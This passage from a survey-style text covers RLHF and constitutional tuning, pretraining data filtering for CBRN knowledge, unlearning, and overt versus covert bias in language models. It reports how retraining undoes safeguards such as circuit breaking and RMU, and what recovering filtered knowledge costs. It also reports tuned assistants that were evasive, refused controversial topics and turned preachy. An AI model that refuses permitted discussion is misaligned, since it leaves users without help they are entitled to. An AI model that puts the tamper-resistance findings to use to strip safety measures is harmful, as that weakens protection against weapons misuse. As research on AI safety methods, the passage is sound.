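PALMS is itself curation, because its makers decided what every text was for, wrote down the policy behind it and chose the writer. In September 2021, three months after it appeared, Bender and colleagues called it a "partial proof of concept". "Partial" is fair, because OpenAI's data policy kept the seventy broad questions and their answers private. The whole dataset would have taken an hour and a half to read, but outsiders couldn't read most of it.

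Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the model tuned on their small dataset was extrapolating from text in GPT-3's pretraining corpus that already showed the behaviour they wanted. They warned that the process might therefore work less well for cultures with little text in the corpus. If so, tuning can't make up for the lack of text from people the crawler missed, who were the people Bender and her co-authors were most concerned about.

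### How human ratings become a training signal

PALMS used only example answers. InstructGPT added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has since become a standard part of tuning. Choosing the better of two poems is easier for a person than writing a good one, and RLHF takes advantage of this.

Ouyang and colleagues began with about 13,000 prompts. Paid contractors called labelers wrote most of them, and OpenAI's customers supplied the rest. The labelers also wrote a good answer to each prompt, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers through supervised fine-tuning.

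Next, the labelers compared answers that models had written. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, so this is an efficient way to collect comparisons. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a smaller relative of GPT-3 that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

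$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a labeler would prefer the first answer. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers without any human involvement. An algorithm then adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. If $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model at the start of this step, the aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

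$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The reward model only approximates the labelers' judgment, so without the penalty the language model may drift towards strange answers that happen to score well. The penalty keeps the tuned model close to its starting point, GPT-3 after a little imitation training, and so fairly close to the base model.

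A short calculation shows what the penalty implies. For a given prompt, the probabilities that maximise the objective are

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Ideal tuning multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose the starting model answers a question abusively 20% of the time, and abusive answers score one point lower than polite ones. The abusive share falls to about 3% with $\beta=0.5$ and to about 0.2% with $\beta=0.2$. It never reaches zero, and an answer that the starting model could not give stays impossible. Actual training only approximates this ideal, but the formula explains why supporters of tuning want a base model with wide knowledge, and why critics suspect that tuning makes a bias less visible without removing it.

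RLHF made OpenAI's model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of tuning. They acknowledged that this text might also bring back undesirable behaviour, and they suggested filtering it for toxicity. Even this paper, then, proposed to improve tuning partly by improving the data.

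### What InstructGPT improved

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, so for OpenAI's customers, tuning was more useful than making the model a hundred times larger. The tuned models also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should only use information from the prompt.

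The results on the critics' complaints were much weaker. Ouyang and colleagues used the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the 2020 experiment on unprovoked abuse. When also told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no better, and when told to be toxic it was much worse, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

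InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3 on two standard tests, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which consist of paired sentences that can reveal a stereotype. An unbiased model should give both sentences in a pair equal probability. InstructGPT's bias increased when it was told to be respectful. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern and thought the instructed model might be more certain of everything, whether or not the sentence it favoured was the stereotyped one.

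This result doesn't rule out reducing bias through tuning. The labelers ranked answers to customers' requests for text such as stories and summaries, and no part of the training rewarded a model for assigning two sentences equal probability. OpenAI also prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm during training, though it reversed that order when evaluating the models. The result shows that developers can't expect a stereotype to disappear as a by-product of making a model more helpful. Later studies have looked at tuning aimed directly at bias.

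### Anthropic's assistant and its constitution

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave harm more weight. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless", criteria chosen partly because they are easy to remember. The researchers expected these criteria to conflict, for example when someone asks for help in hurting others. They also found that a suitable prompt alone could improve a large model's choices between better and worse answers, with little or no loss of ability.

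The company turned to RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers talked to a model and picked the more helpful of two answers at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke it and picked the more harmful answer. Models trained on both sets of choices were less harmful than models trained on helpfulness alone. But the crowdworkers had rewarded evasion, and the models often refused to discuss controversial subjects and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. The paper also raises the concern that its methods align models only "on the surface", and reports that the tuned models' gender biases closely tracked those of the base models.

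In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human ratings of harm with sixteen written principles. They started with a model tuned only to be helpful, which complies with almost any request. They had it criticise its own answer against a randomly chosen principle, then rewrite the answer. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model first recommends an app. Its revised answer explains that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers collected four rounds of revision for each of 182,831 provocative prompts, most of which a model had written, and fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers and ordinary helpful ones.

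The second stage resembles RLHF, except that a model replaces people in judging harmfulness. The newly tuned model writes two answers to a provocative prompt, and another model gets a multiple-choice question about them. In one version of the question, it must choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it assigns to the two options serve as the rating. Bai and colleagues combined these ratings with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and then continued as in standard RLHF.

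Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than earlier ones of similar helpfulness, and it almost never gave evasive answers. Some of the difference in harmfulness comes from a change in the instructions. Workers in the new comparison were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over one that avoided the question, while the older models were trained on ratings in which workers chose the less harmful answer. With too much training, the new assistant became preachy and told people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

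Bai and colleagues also argued that their method is more transparent. RLHF usually needs tens of thousands of human ratings, and even when a company publishes them, nobody can read them all and summarise their combined effect. This closely resembles the complaint about documentation debt, but applies to the tuning data. Their method instead uses sixteen principles, which anyone can read in a few minutes. But the principles leave much undefined. Several tell the model to avoid what is harmful, unethical or racist, and what the model treats as racist depends largely on its pretraining text.

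The method also illustrates Goldberg's and Buckman's point, since a model must be able to recognise a racist answer to criticise it. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were considerably better at identifying harm, and that reasoning step by step helped further.

### Whose preferences?

If tuning decides how a model behaves, the people who supply the examples and ratings have a lot of influence. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. It chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text and how often they agreed with the researchers. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so a disagreement would usually have gone unnoticed.

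Researchers and customers also influenced the model, alongside the contractors. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. Customers supplied most of the prompts in the later stages, and OpenAI had drawn them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the employees' networks. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that they had aligned the model to these particular people and not to "human values" in general. A new set of labelers who hadn't contributed to the training also preferred InstructGPT, by similar margins. This suggests that the preference didn't just reflect the original contractors' personal quirks, but the new labelers came from the same suppliers, so the result is little evidence about people outside that workforce.

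Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving a minority's judgments more weight when a text concerns that minority, or training different models for groups with different values. Both ideas are easier to carry out with 33,000 ranked prompts than with a web crawl. A company can choose its labelers but not who has written on the internet. But Ouyang and colleagues used forty labelers, far fewer than the Reddit users whose influence on GPT-2's corpus Bender and her co-authors criticised.

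The values in PALMS came from an even smaller group. Solaiman and Dennison based their positions on American and international human rights law, and they acknowledged that their perspective was American. They also wrote that no single body should have the power to decide how models ought to behave everywhere. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a study of conflicting values in GPT-3, describes small targeted datasets as promising but stresses that the engineers, writers and evaluators all bring their own values. It raises the same concern about tuning that relies on very small groups of crowdworkers.

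Written principles make it easier to see whose values a model follows, but someone still has to write them. Bai and colleagues chose theirs "in a fairly ad hoc" way for research and thought that a wider group should rewrite them. They added that every developer of a general AI system ends up choosing some principles, even if they stay hidden. Rogers had made a similar point about choosing a corpus.

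### Was tuning an answer to the critics?

Tuning with human preferences predates the 2021 paper *Stochastic Parrots*. Researchers were using it by 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and by 2020 they had applied it to writing summaries. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as part of this research programme, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, including future systems that may surpass human abilities. This aim differs from the critics' concern about who is missing from a web crawl. Ouyang and colleagues cite *Stochastic Parrots* among other works as evidence that language models can be biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. They thus accepted much of the critics' diagnosis, but their method came from the earlier research on human preferences.

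PALMS is more closely connected to the critics. Solaiman and Dennison cite the 2021 paper when discussing the biases in GPT models and the need to judge a model's behaviour in its social context, and they thank Gebru for comments on a draft. However, the project began with a customer's request.

The discussion in the Gopher paper comes closest to a direct reply. Rae and colleagues credit Bender and her co-authors with identifying many dangers, including memorised data, the cost of training, outdated text, bias and toxicity. They then argue that developers should deal with many such harms after pretraining.

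A year later, DeepMind qualified this answer. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the paper on a chatbot called Sparrow, repeats that most harms are best handled downstream, but says that its method only works on harms that a rater can spot in particular answers without much help. For privacy, and for the questions of social, linguistic and environmental justice that Bender and her co-authors had raised, it calls for measures during pretraining as well. Like output filters, raters have difficulty with stereotypes because they see one answer at a time.

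*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its new family of models, states that developers filtered the training data for high-risk content but reduced safety risks mostly through post-training. They concentrated on the small share of requests likely to draw a harmful answer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes post-training as an integral part of making a model, and adds that there is evidence its effect is "relatively shallow" compared with that of pretraining.

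## The case for filtering dangerous knowledge out before training

A model that declines to discuss nerve agents may still have everything it learned about them in pretraining. Supporters of filtering argue that tuning rarely removes what a base model has learned, so developers should keep some knowledge out of the pretraining text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe removing an ability from a base model as "extremely hard".

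In 2021, Bender and colleagues were mainly concerned with bias and with the people whose writing a corpus leaves out. Newer filters target knowledge that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. This problem is narrower and, in one respect, easier. A stereotype comes from the proportions of a whole corpus, which a filter that judges one document at a time can hardly change. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) suspect that a model learns technical facts, by contrast, from a small subset of documents, which a filter has some chance of finding.

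The formula for ideal RLHF also supports filtering. It implies that tuning can make an answer very rare but not impossible, unless the starting model already couldn't give it. Filtering tries to produce a starting model that can't give dangerous answers.

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train the refusals away, and its developer can't recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues note that open models tend to be only six to twelve months behind closed ones.

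### Unlearning and tamper resistance

Developers can also try to delete knowledge after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. Circuit breaking similarly scrambles the model's internal activity when the subject comes up. Both can work well as long as nobody trains the model further.

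Researchers test these safeguards by acting as someone who has downloaded the model and wants to restore the missing knowledge. They train it further on the missing subject and measure how long it takes to catch up with a model that never had the safeguard. The longer it takes, the higher the safeguard's tamper resistance. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper it co-led, the non-profit EleutherAI distinguishes this from tamper robustness, which would mean withstanding any amount of training on good data. It does not expect filtering to be that robust, but hopes that resistance is enough against people who have little good data.

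O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on Wikipedia articles chosen because they had nothing to do with dangerous biology. The articles can't have taught the model the answers it had stopped giving, so it must still have had them. Models that had never seen the dangerous text didn't learn those answers from the same articles.

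### Choosing a classifier

Filtering only has this advantage if the filter catches the right documents. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of classifier in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). The one that used the least compute looked for names from a list of CBRN terms, and another learned from words and pairs of words. A third used two language models, one of them trained on extra CBRN text. If that model predicted a document much better than the other did, the document was probably about weapons.

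The two best classifiers used a "constitution", here a written account of what counts as harmful. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, prompted with the constitution. The other was a much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on labelled examples.

The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude write some. Claude answered ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version of Claude without safety training answered questions about weapons to produce the harmful ones. On these documents, Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.96 and the small model 0.94. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1.

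Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues had the small model scan everything and, in one variant, added Sonnet as a second step. Filtering with both steps did not lower the trained model's score on weapons questions. It scored slightly higher than a model trained on unfiltered text, even though Sonnet had come first in the earlier test. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. That seems likely, since the synthetic documents were all a chatbot's answers to exam questions, and little of the web reads like that. Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, while a fine-tuned classifier can learn to recognize it from examples.

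They chose the small model on its own. Their main result compares two models trained from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one with the filter and one without. On multiple-choice questions about CBRN weapons, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because each question has four options, guessing alone scores 25%, so Chen and colleagues measured the fall against what the unfiltered model achieved beyond guessing:

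$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}=\frac{2.9}{8.7}\approx 33\%$$

The headline figure of 33% is therefore a fall of 2.9 percentage points. Even the unfiltered model did poorly on the questions. If each model had learned some answers and guessed the rest, the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of them and the filtered model about 8%. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, which makes the 33% uncertain by several points. Filtering caused no significant drop on prose, code or general knowledge, but two thirds of the measured knowledge remained. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training could restore what filtering had removed.

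### A filter that survived retraining

O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with the same design but different data filters. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

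The filter begins with a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, which a language model extracted from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus, and about 92% of pretraining documents pass this way. A classifier checks the rest and removes those it classifies as dangerous, so a page that only tells people to cover their coughs should stay in. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

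The strictest version, the "strong filter", removed every document the blocklist caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents, without using the classifier. Bender and colleagues had criticised the same general kind of blocklist, though this one's task is probably easier, because a technical term indicates a document's subject fairly well, and much better than a swearword indicates its attitude. The "weak filter" treated the pretraining documents the same way, but in a final 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text it used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had caught.

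Filtering brought scores on WMDP-Bio close to chance. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering when the model was given the four answer options, but worse when it wasn't. The paper reports no apparent loss of unrelated abilities, although EleutherAI's post mentions a slight drop with the strong filter on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, in 10,000 steps. The models' scores rose but ended below the unfiltered model's. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Stephen Casper, who led the study with Kyle O'Brien, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the results, since the retrained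 models had learned some of the missing biology.

O'Brien and colleagues are more careful. They describe 300 million tokens as "not a very large amount", and it is only about 0.06% of the pretraining text. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can probably run several thousand for little more money. They expected good data to be the main obstacle. Making the WMDP questions and document collections cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

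### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information it reads in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models were close to guessing without the abstract but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it. Filtering had kept the facts out of the parameters but left the ability to use them, so a filtered model that can search the web may find what its developer removed.

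Tuning was more useful here. Circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the subject, wherever the facts come from, and filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. Across all the attacks, the combination did better than either method alone. But it failed when the researchers retrained the model and then supplied the abstract. Retraining probably disabled the circuit breaking, so the model could then read the abstract as well as any other model.

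In 2025 O'Brien didn't think this mattered much, because someone with a search tool and the right papers could read them without a model's help, and chatbots then added little. He has since changed his mind. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) writes that filtering alone is "insufficient for open-weight safety" and worries that his paper was too optimistic. He points out that he can write code himself but still gets an enormous amount of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. A model could similarly help someone a great deal even if they already have the documents.

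The same result can be an advantage for a company that keeps its parameters private. EleutherAI suggests that the company could train one filtered model for all users and let it consult a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted user is asking.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Rathi and Radford wanted to filter individual tokens. They cite GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from short quotations in otherwise English pages. A document filter could have removed that French only by discarding a lot of English with it.

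Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These were too small to show much dangerous knowledge, so the researchers removed medical knowledge and tried to preserve biology. To identify medical tokens, they used a tool that breaks down the internal activity of an existing model, Google's Gemma 2, into features that people can describe. One feature might respond to references to health and another to research on a particular drug. They labelled a token "medical" if it strongly activated at least two medical features. The label could spread to neighbouring tokens, covering "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken far too much computation, so they used the labels to train a small classifier.

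The researchers tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. In loss masking, the token stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. In removal, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees the original.

The largest model trained with removal had a "compute slowdown" of over 7,000 on medicine, against about 30 for document filtering. To calculate this, suppose that training the filtered model took an amount of computing $C$, and that its loss on medical text is $\ell$. An unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with a smaller amount, $C_0(\ell)$. The slowdown is

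$$\frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}$$

The filtered model was therefore about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. The exact figure deserves some caution because Rathi and Radford apparently had to extend the trend beyond their smallest model to get it. Their models span only about a 100-fold range in computing. But other tests support the conclusion that removal works. On two medical exams the filtered models scored around chance, and in free conversation one said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology but had no effect on more distant subjects.

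A separate test measured how hard the filter is to undo, and its numbers were much smaller than the 7,000. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token removal as after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues reported a more than tenfold advantage over unlearning, which evidently doesn't hold for every document filter.

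Rathi and Radford also addressed an objection from supporters of tuning, that a model must know about a subject to properly decline questions on it. They trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

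Their explanation is that the model only has to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This would also explain why the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but not to refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another. The explanation doesn't apply to toxicity, where the words are familiar and only their use is objectionable.

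### Eighty dollars of computing

The least encouraging result about durability comes from models of proteins. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and a protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters. These models are useful in medicine but could also help someone design a more harmful virus, and their developers typically release them with open weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), working with the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

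The filter grew more effective as the models got bigger. One test compared a model's ranking of mutations by their effect with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the score for viral proteins by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models thus got 36% of the benefit of scale on viral proteins, but 99% on other proteins. However, most of the filter's effect came from a single viral family, the retroviruses, whose mutations the unfiltered models ranked best.

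Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins. Models of every size recovered their average performance within 1.4 billion tokens. The largest took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a specialised AI chip, to recover the ability to fill in hidden letters, which cost $47 to $79. It recovered the ability to predict mutations sooner, for roughly $16 to $23. Retraining made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with what they regained.

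The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Their data allow only rough estimates. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the cost grew roughly in proportion to size, but between 150 and 650 million, it grew at least ninefold for a model about four times as large. The cost for a model a hundred times larger than their biggest would be a few thousand dollars at the first rate and up to several hundred thousand at the second.

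### Why the results on durability differ

O'Brien and colleagues presented filtering as durable because it lasted much longer than unlearning. Maiwald and colleagues used a similar amount of computing but concluded that filtering wasn't durable, because they compared their result with what an attacker could afford. They estimate that a retraining run from the *Deep Ignorance* study would cost about $50 for someone who already had the data.

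Maiwald and colleagues also describe the 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance. But in the original study, the filtered models hadn't caught up when training ended, so the $50 covers only a partial recovery. Full recovery would cost more, but the study didn't establish how much.

The remaining explanations are inference, because no experiment has changed one factor at a time. Data is probably the most important factor. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, and Maiwald and colleagues did not include the effort of finding them in their estimate. They accept that leaving it out may not be reasonable for other subjects. A written account of how to make a weapon is harder to find than a protein sequence, and its accuracy is harder to check. The protein models were also retrained on more text.

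The choice of test probably matters too. Two other groups retrained ordinary filtered models to compare with their own methods, and got very different figures. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medicine from models trained on educational web pages.

| Study | Parameters | Test of recovery | Effect of retraining on the filtered model |
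|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Exam questions on risky biology | Still behind after 305 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Filling in hidden parts of viral proteins | Caught up within 1.4 billion tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Predicting Wikipedia articles on biology | Caught up after 85 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Predicting medical research papers | Caught up after 0.1 million tokens |

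The last figure, 100,000 tokens, is about the length of one novel, which is too little to learn medicine from. The filtered model was probably learning mostly how medical papers are written. The unfiltered model had learned from web pages, so it wasn't especially good at predicting research papers either, and the filtered model may have needed only some practice with the style to match it. In the Wikipedia experiment, the training text and the test articles had the same style, so there was less to gain from practising it. Catching up took 85 million tokens, over half as much biology as the whole corpus contained. Familiarity with style helps even less on exam questions. If this explanation is right, tests based on predicting text can understate how well a filter works against someone who wants facts.

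### Dangerous and useful biology

Even a durable filter would not be worthwhile if it removed too much of biology. The knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make weapons. Critics argue that a capable model could work out the dangerous knowledge from what a narrow filter leaves in, and that a broad filter would make the model useless to the scientists who might benefit most.

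The experiments partly support this objection. Chen and colleagues found that an aggressive CBRN filter did most of its damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in the *Deep Ignorance* study, set to catch 98% of dangerous documents, had a precision of only 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medical documents harmed performance on biology questions about a third as much as on medical ones and had almost no effect on general knowledge.

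Supporters reply that removing harmless documents damages a model less than it might seem. In *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist discarded about one document in twelve, mostly with little effect on the benchmarks. EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. Developers can also replace what they remove. For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues substituted documents that contained suspicious terms but that the classifier had approved, so the training data still included plenty of science. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents preserves more harmless knowledge too. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, models trained this way retained more biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

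This is a good answer for a model that has to pass a biology exam, but it is less convincing for one that has to help with research, because none of these tests measured that ability. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, which scientists would most want to use.

A related objection is that a clever enough model could work out the missing facts. A reader raised this with O'Brien when the paper came out, arguing that a model would reconstruct dangerous knowledge using the same reasoning that makes it useful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether and when models can learn dangerous capabilities from harmless training data.

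The protein study gives mixed evidence on whether related knowledge can replace what was filtered out. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the models lost ability mainly on those families and didn't make up for it from the others. But training the filtered model on laboratory data about non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap in predicting viral mutations between it and the unfiltered model, which had not yet been trained on that data. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Related knowledge evidently replaced some of what was missing. None of the models in these experiments could reason at length about a problem or look things up over several days, so the results may understate what a leading model could reconstruct.

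### Confining or suppressing what a filter misses

A filter can also overlook dangerous documents. The model then learns from them like any others, and larger models tend to learn more from fewer examples. Gradient routing is meant to limit the damage by controlling where in the network a model stores what it learns.

Shilov and colleagues set aside a small part of their network for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only that part. For articles that were definitely about something else, they switched the part off so that the model learned to work without it. After training, they set that part's parameters to zero. The method also helped with unlabelled text, because once the labelled articles had made one part of the network good at a subject, unlabelled articles on the same subject mostly changed that part too. In a separate experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual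 model, 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled, yet the finished model was about as good at Spanish as one trained on fewer than a million.

This method removed more biology knowledge from the Wikipedia model than filtering did, at the same performance on other subjects, and it withstood retraining about as well. RMU failed after retraining on a seventh as much text. The method made training about 5% less efficient.

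Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive subject a small module of its own. In each layer of the network, the output is the sum of what the active modules produce:

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the main module, which is always on, and the others hold subjects such as virology or nuclear physics. Setting $m_i$ to 0 switches a subject off. With four subject modules, a company could offer sixteen combinations from a single training run, and give only virologists access to the virology module. It could also delete the sensitive modules before an open-weight release. This is a practical reply to the objection about useful biology, as long as the useful and dangerous parts can go in different modules. Roland and colleagues accept that separating them may be impossible where they overlap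 heavily.

The modules matched filtering when all the data was labeled and did much better when only half was. Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject as the fraction of normal training needed to learn as much. With half the data labeled, the filtered models scored 0.85 on the removed subjects, having learned from everything the labels missed, while the modular model scored 0.60.

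Roland and colleagues' models ranged from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the effect of plain filtering grew with model size, as it had for Rathi and Radford and in the protein study. They guess that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with any subject, while larger ones also learn the specifics, which a filtered model can't get elsewhere. This trend is encouraging, but 5 billion parameters is still small. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends gradient routing to models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, but to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether tuning would preserve or erode the separation between modules.

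Glarou and Jaggi took a more direct approach. They trained a model on filtered text, but after every fifty steps they added one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, to make the model worse at predicting them. In their largest model, with about a billion parameters, this raised the amount of text needed to undo the safeguard twentyfold, from 0.10 to 2.09 million tokens. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it grew quickly with size. It shrank on a harder test, answering medical questions, where by the end of the retraining the model did no worse than one trained with token filtering. And 2.09 million tokens is about twenty novels' worth of text, which is very little for anyone able to retrain a model.

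O'Brien thinks that open-weight developers have barely begun to invest in stronger methods, and that progress depends more on new science than on scaling up existing techniques. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both approaches in its priorities for biological and chemical security, calling for shared filters to keep weapons-related text out of training data and for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from openly released models so that nobody can easily train it back in.

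## Does tuning remove a bias or hide it?

Tuning leaves much of a model's dangerous knowledge in place, but it might work better on bias, which is a tendency rather than a fact. Whether it does depends on how researchers test for bias. Overt bias shows in what a model writes about a group named in the prompt. Covert bias shows in how the model treats people when the prompt only hints at their group, for example through a dialect or a first name.

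Suppose a company wants to know whether a model is prejudiced against Black job applicants. To measure overt bias, it could ask, "Are Black people worse at managing an office than white people?" and count how often the model answers yes. To measure covert bias, it could ask the model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well two people would manage an office. One wrote, "I been runnin that office two years and ain't nobody quit," and the other wrote, "I have been running that office for two years and nobody has quit." The first sentence is in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, and the second is in standard American English. If the average ratings are 3.1 and 3.9, the covert bias is 0.8 points. A model can always answer no to the first question and still have this gap. InstructGPT showed a similar discrepancy when it wrote few violent stories about "Muslims" but several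 times as many about people with common Muslim names.

Tuning that removes a bias should lower both overt and covert measures of it, while tuning that only hides the bias should lower the overt measure and leave the covert one unchanged. Researchers therefore need to test the base model as well as the tuned one, because a covert bias in the tuned model could be unchanged since pretraining, smaller than it was, or new.

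### Judging speakers by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard English. They put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how probable the model considered various adjectives as the next word. For an adjective $x$, a tweet $t_a$ in the dialect, its translation $t_s$ and a prompt $v(t)$ that contains the text, the comparison comes down to the ratio

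$$\frac{P(x \mid v(t_a))}{P(x \mid v(t_s))}$$

A ratio above 1 for "lazy" means the model associates laziness more with the dialect. The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 that asked Americans to choose adjectives for ethnic groups.

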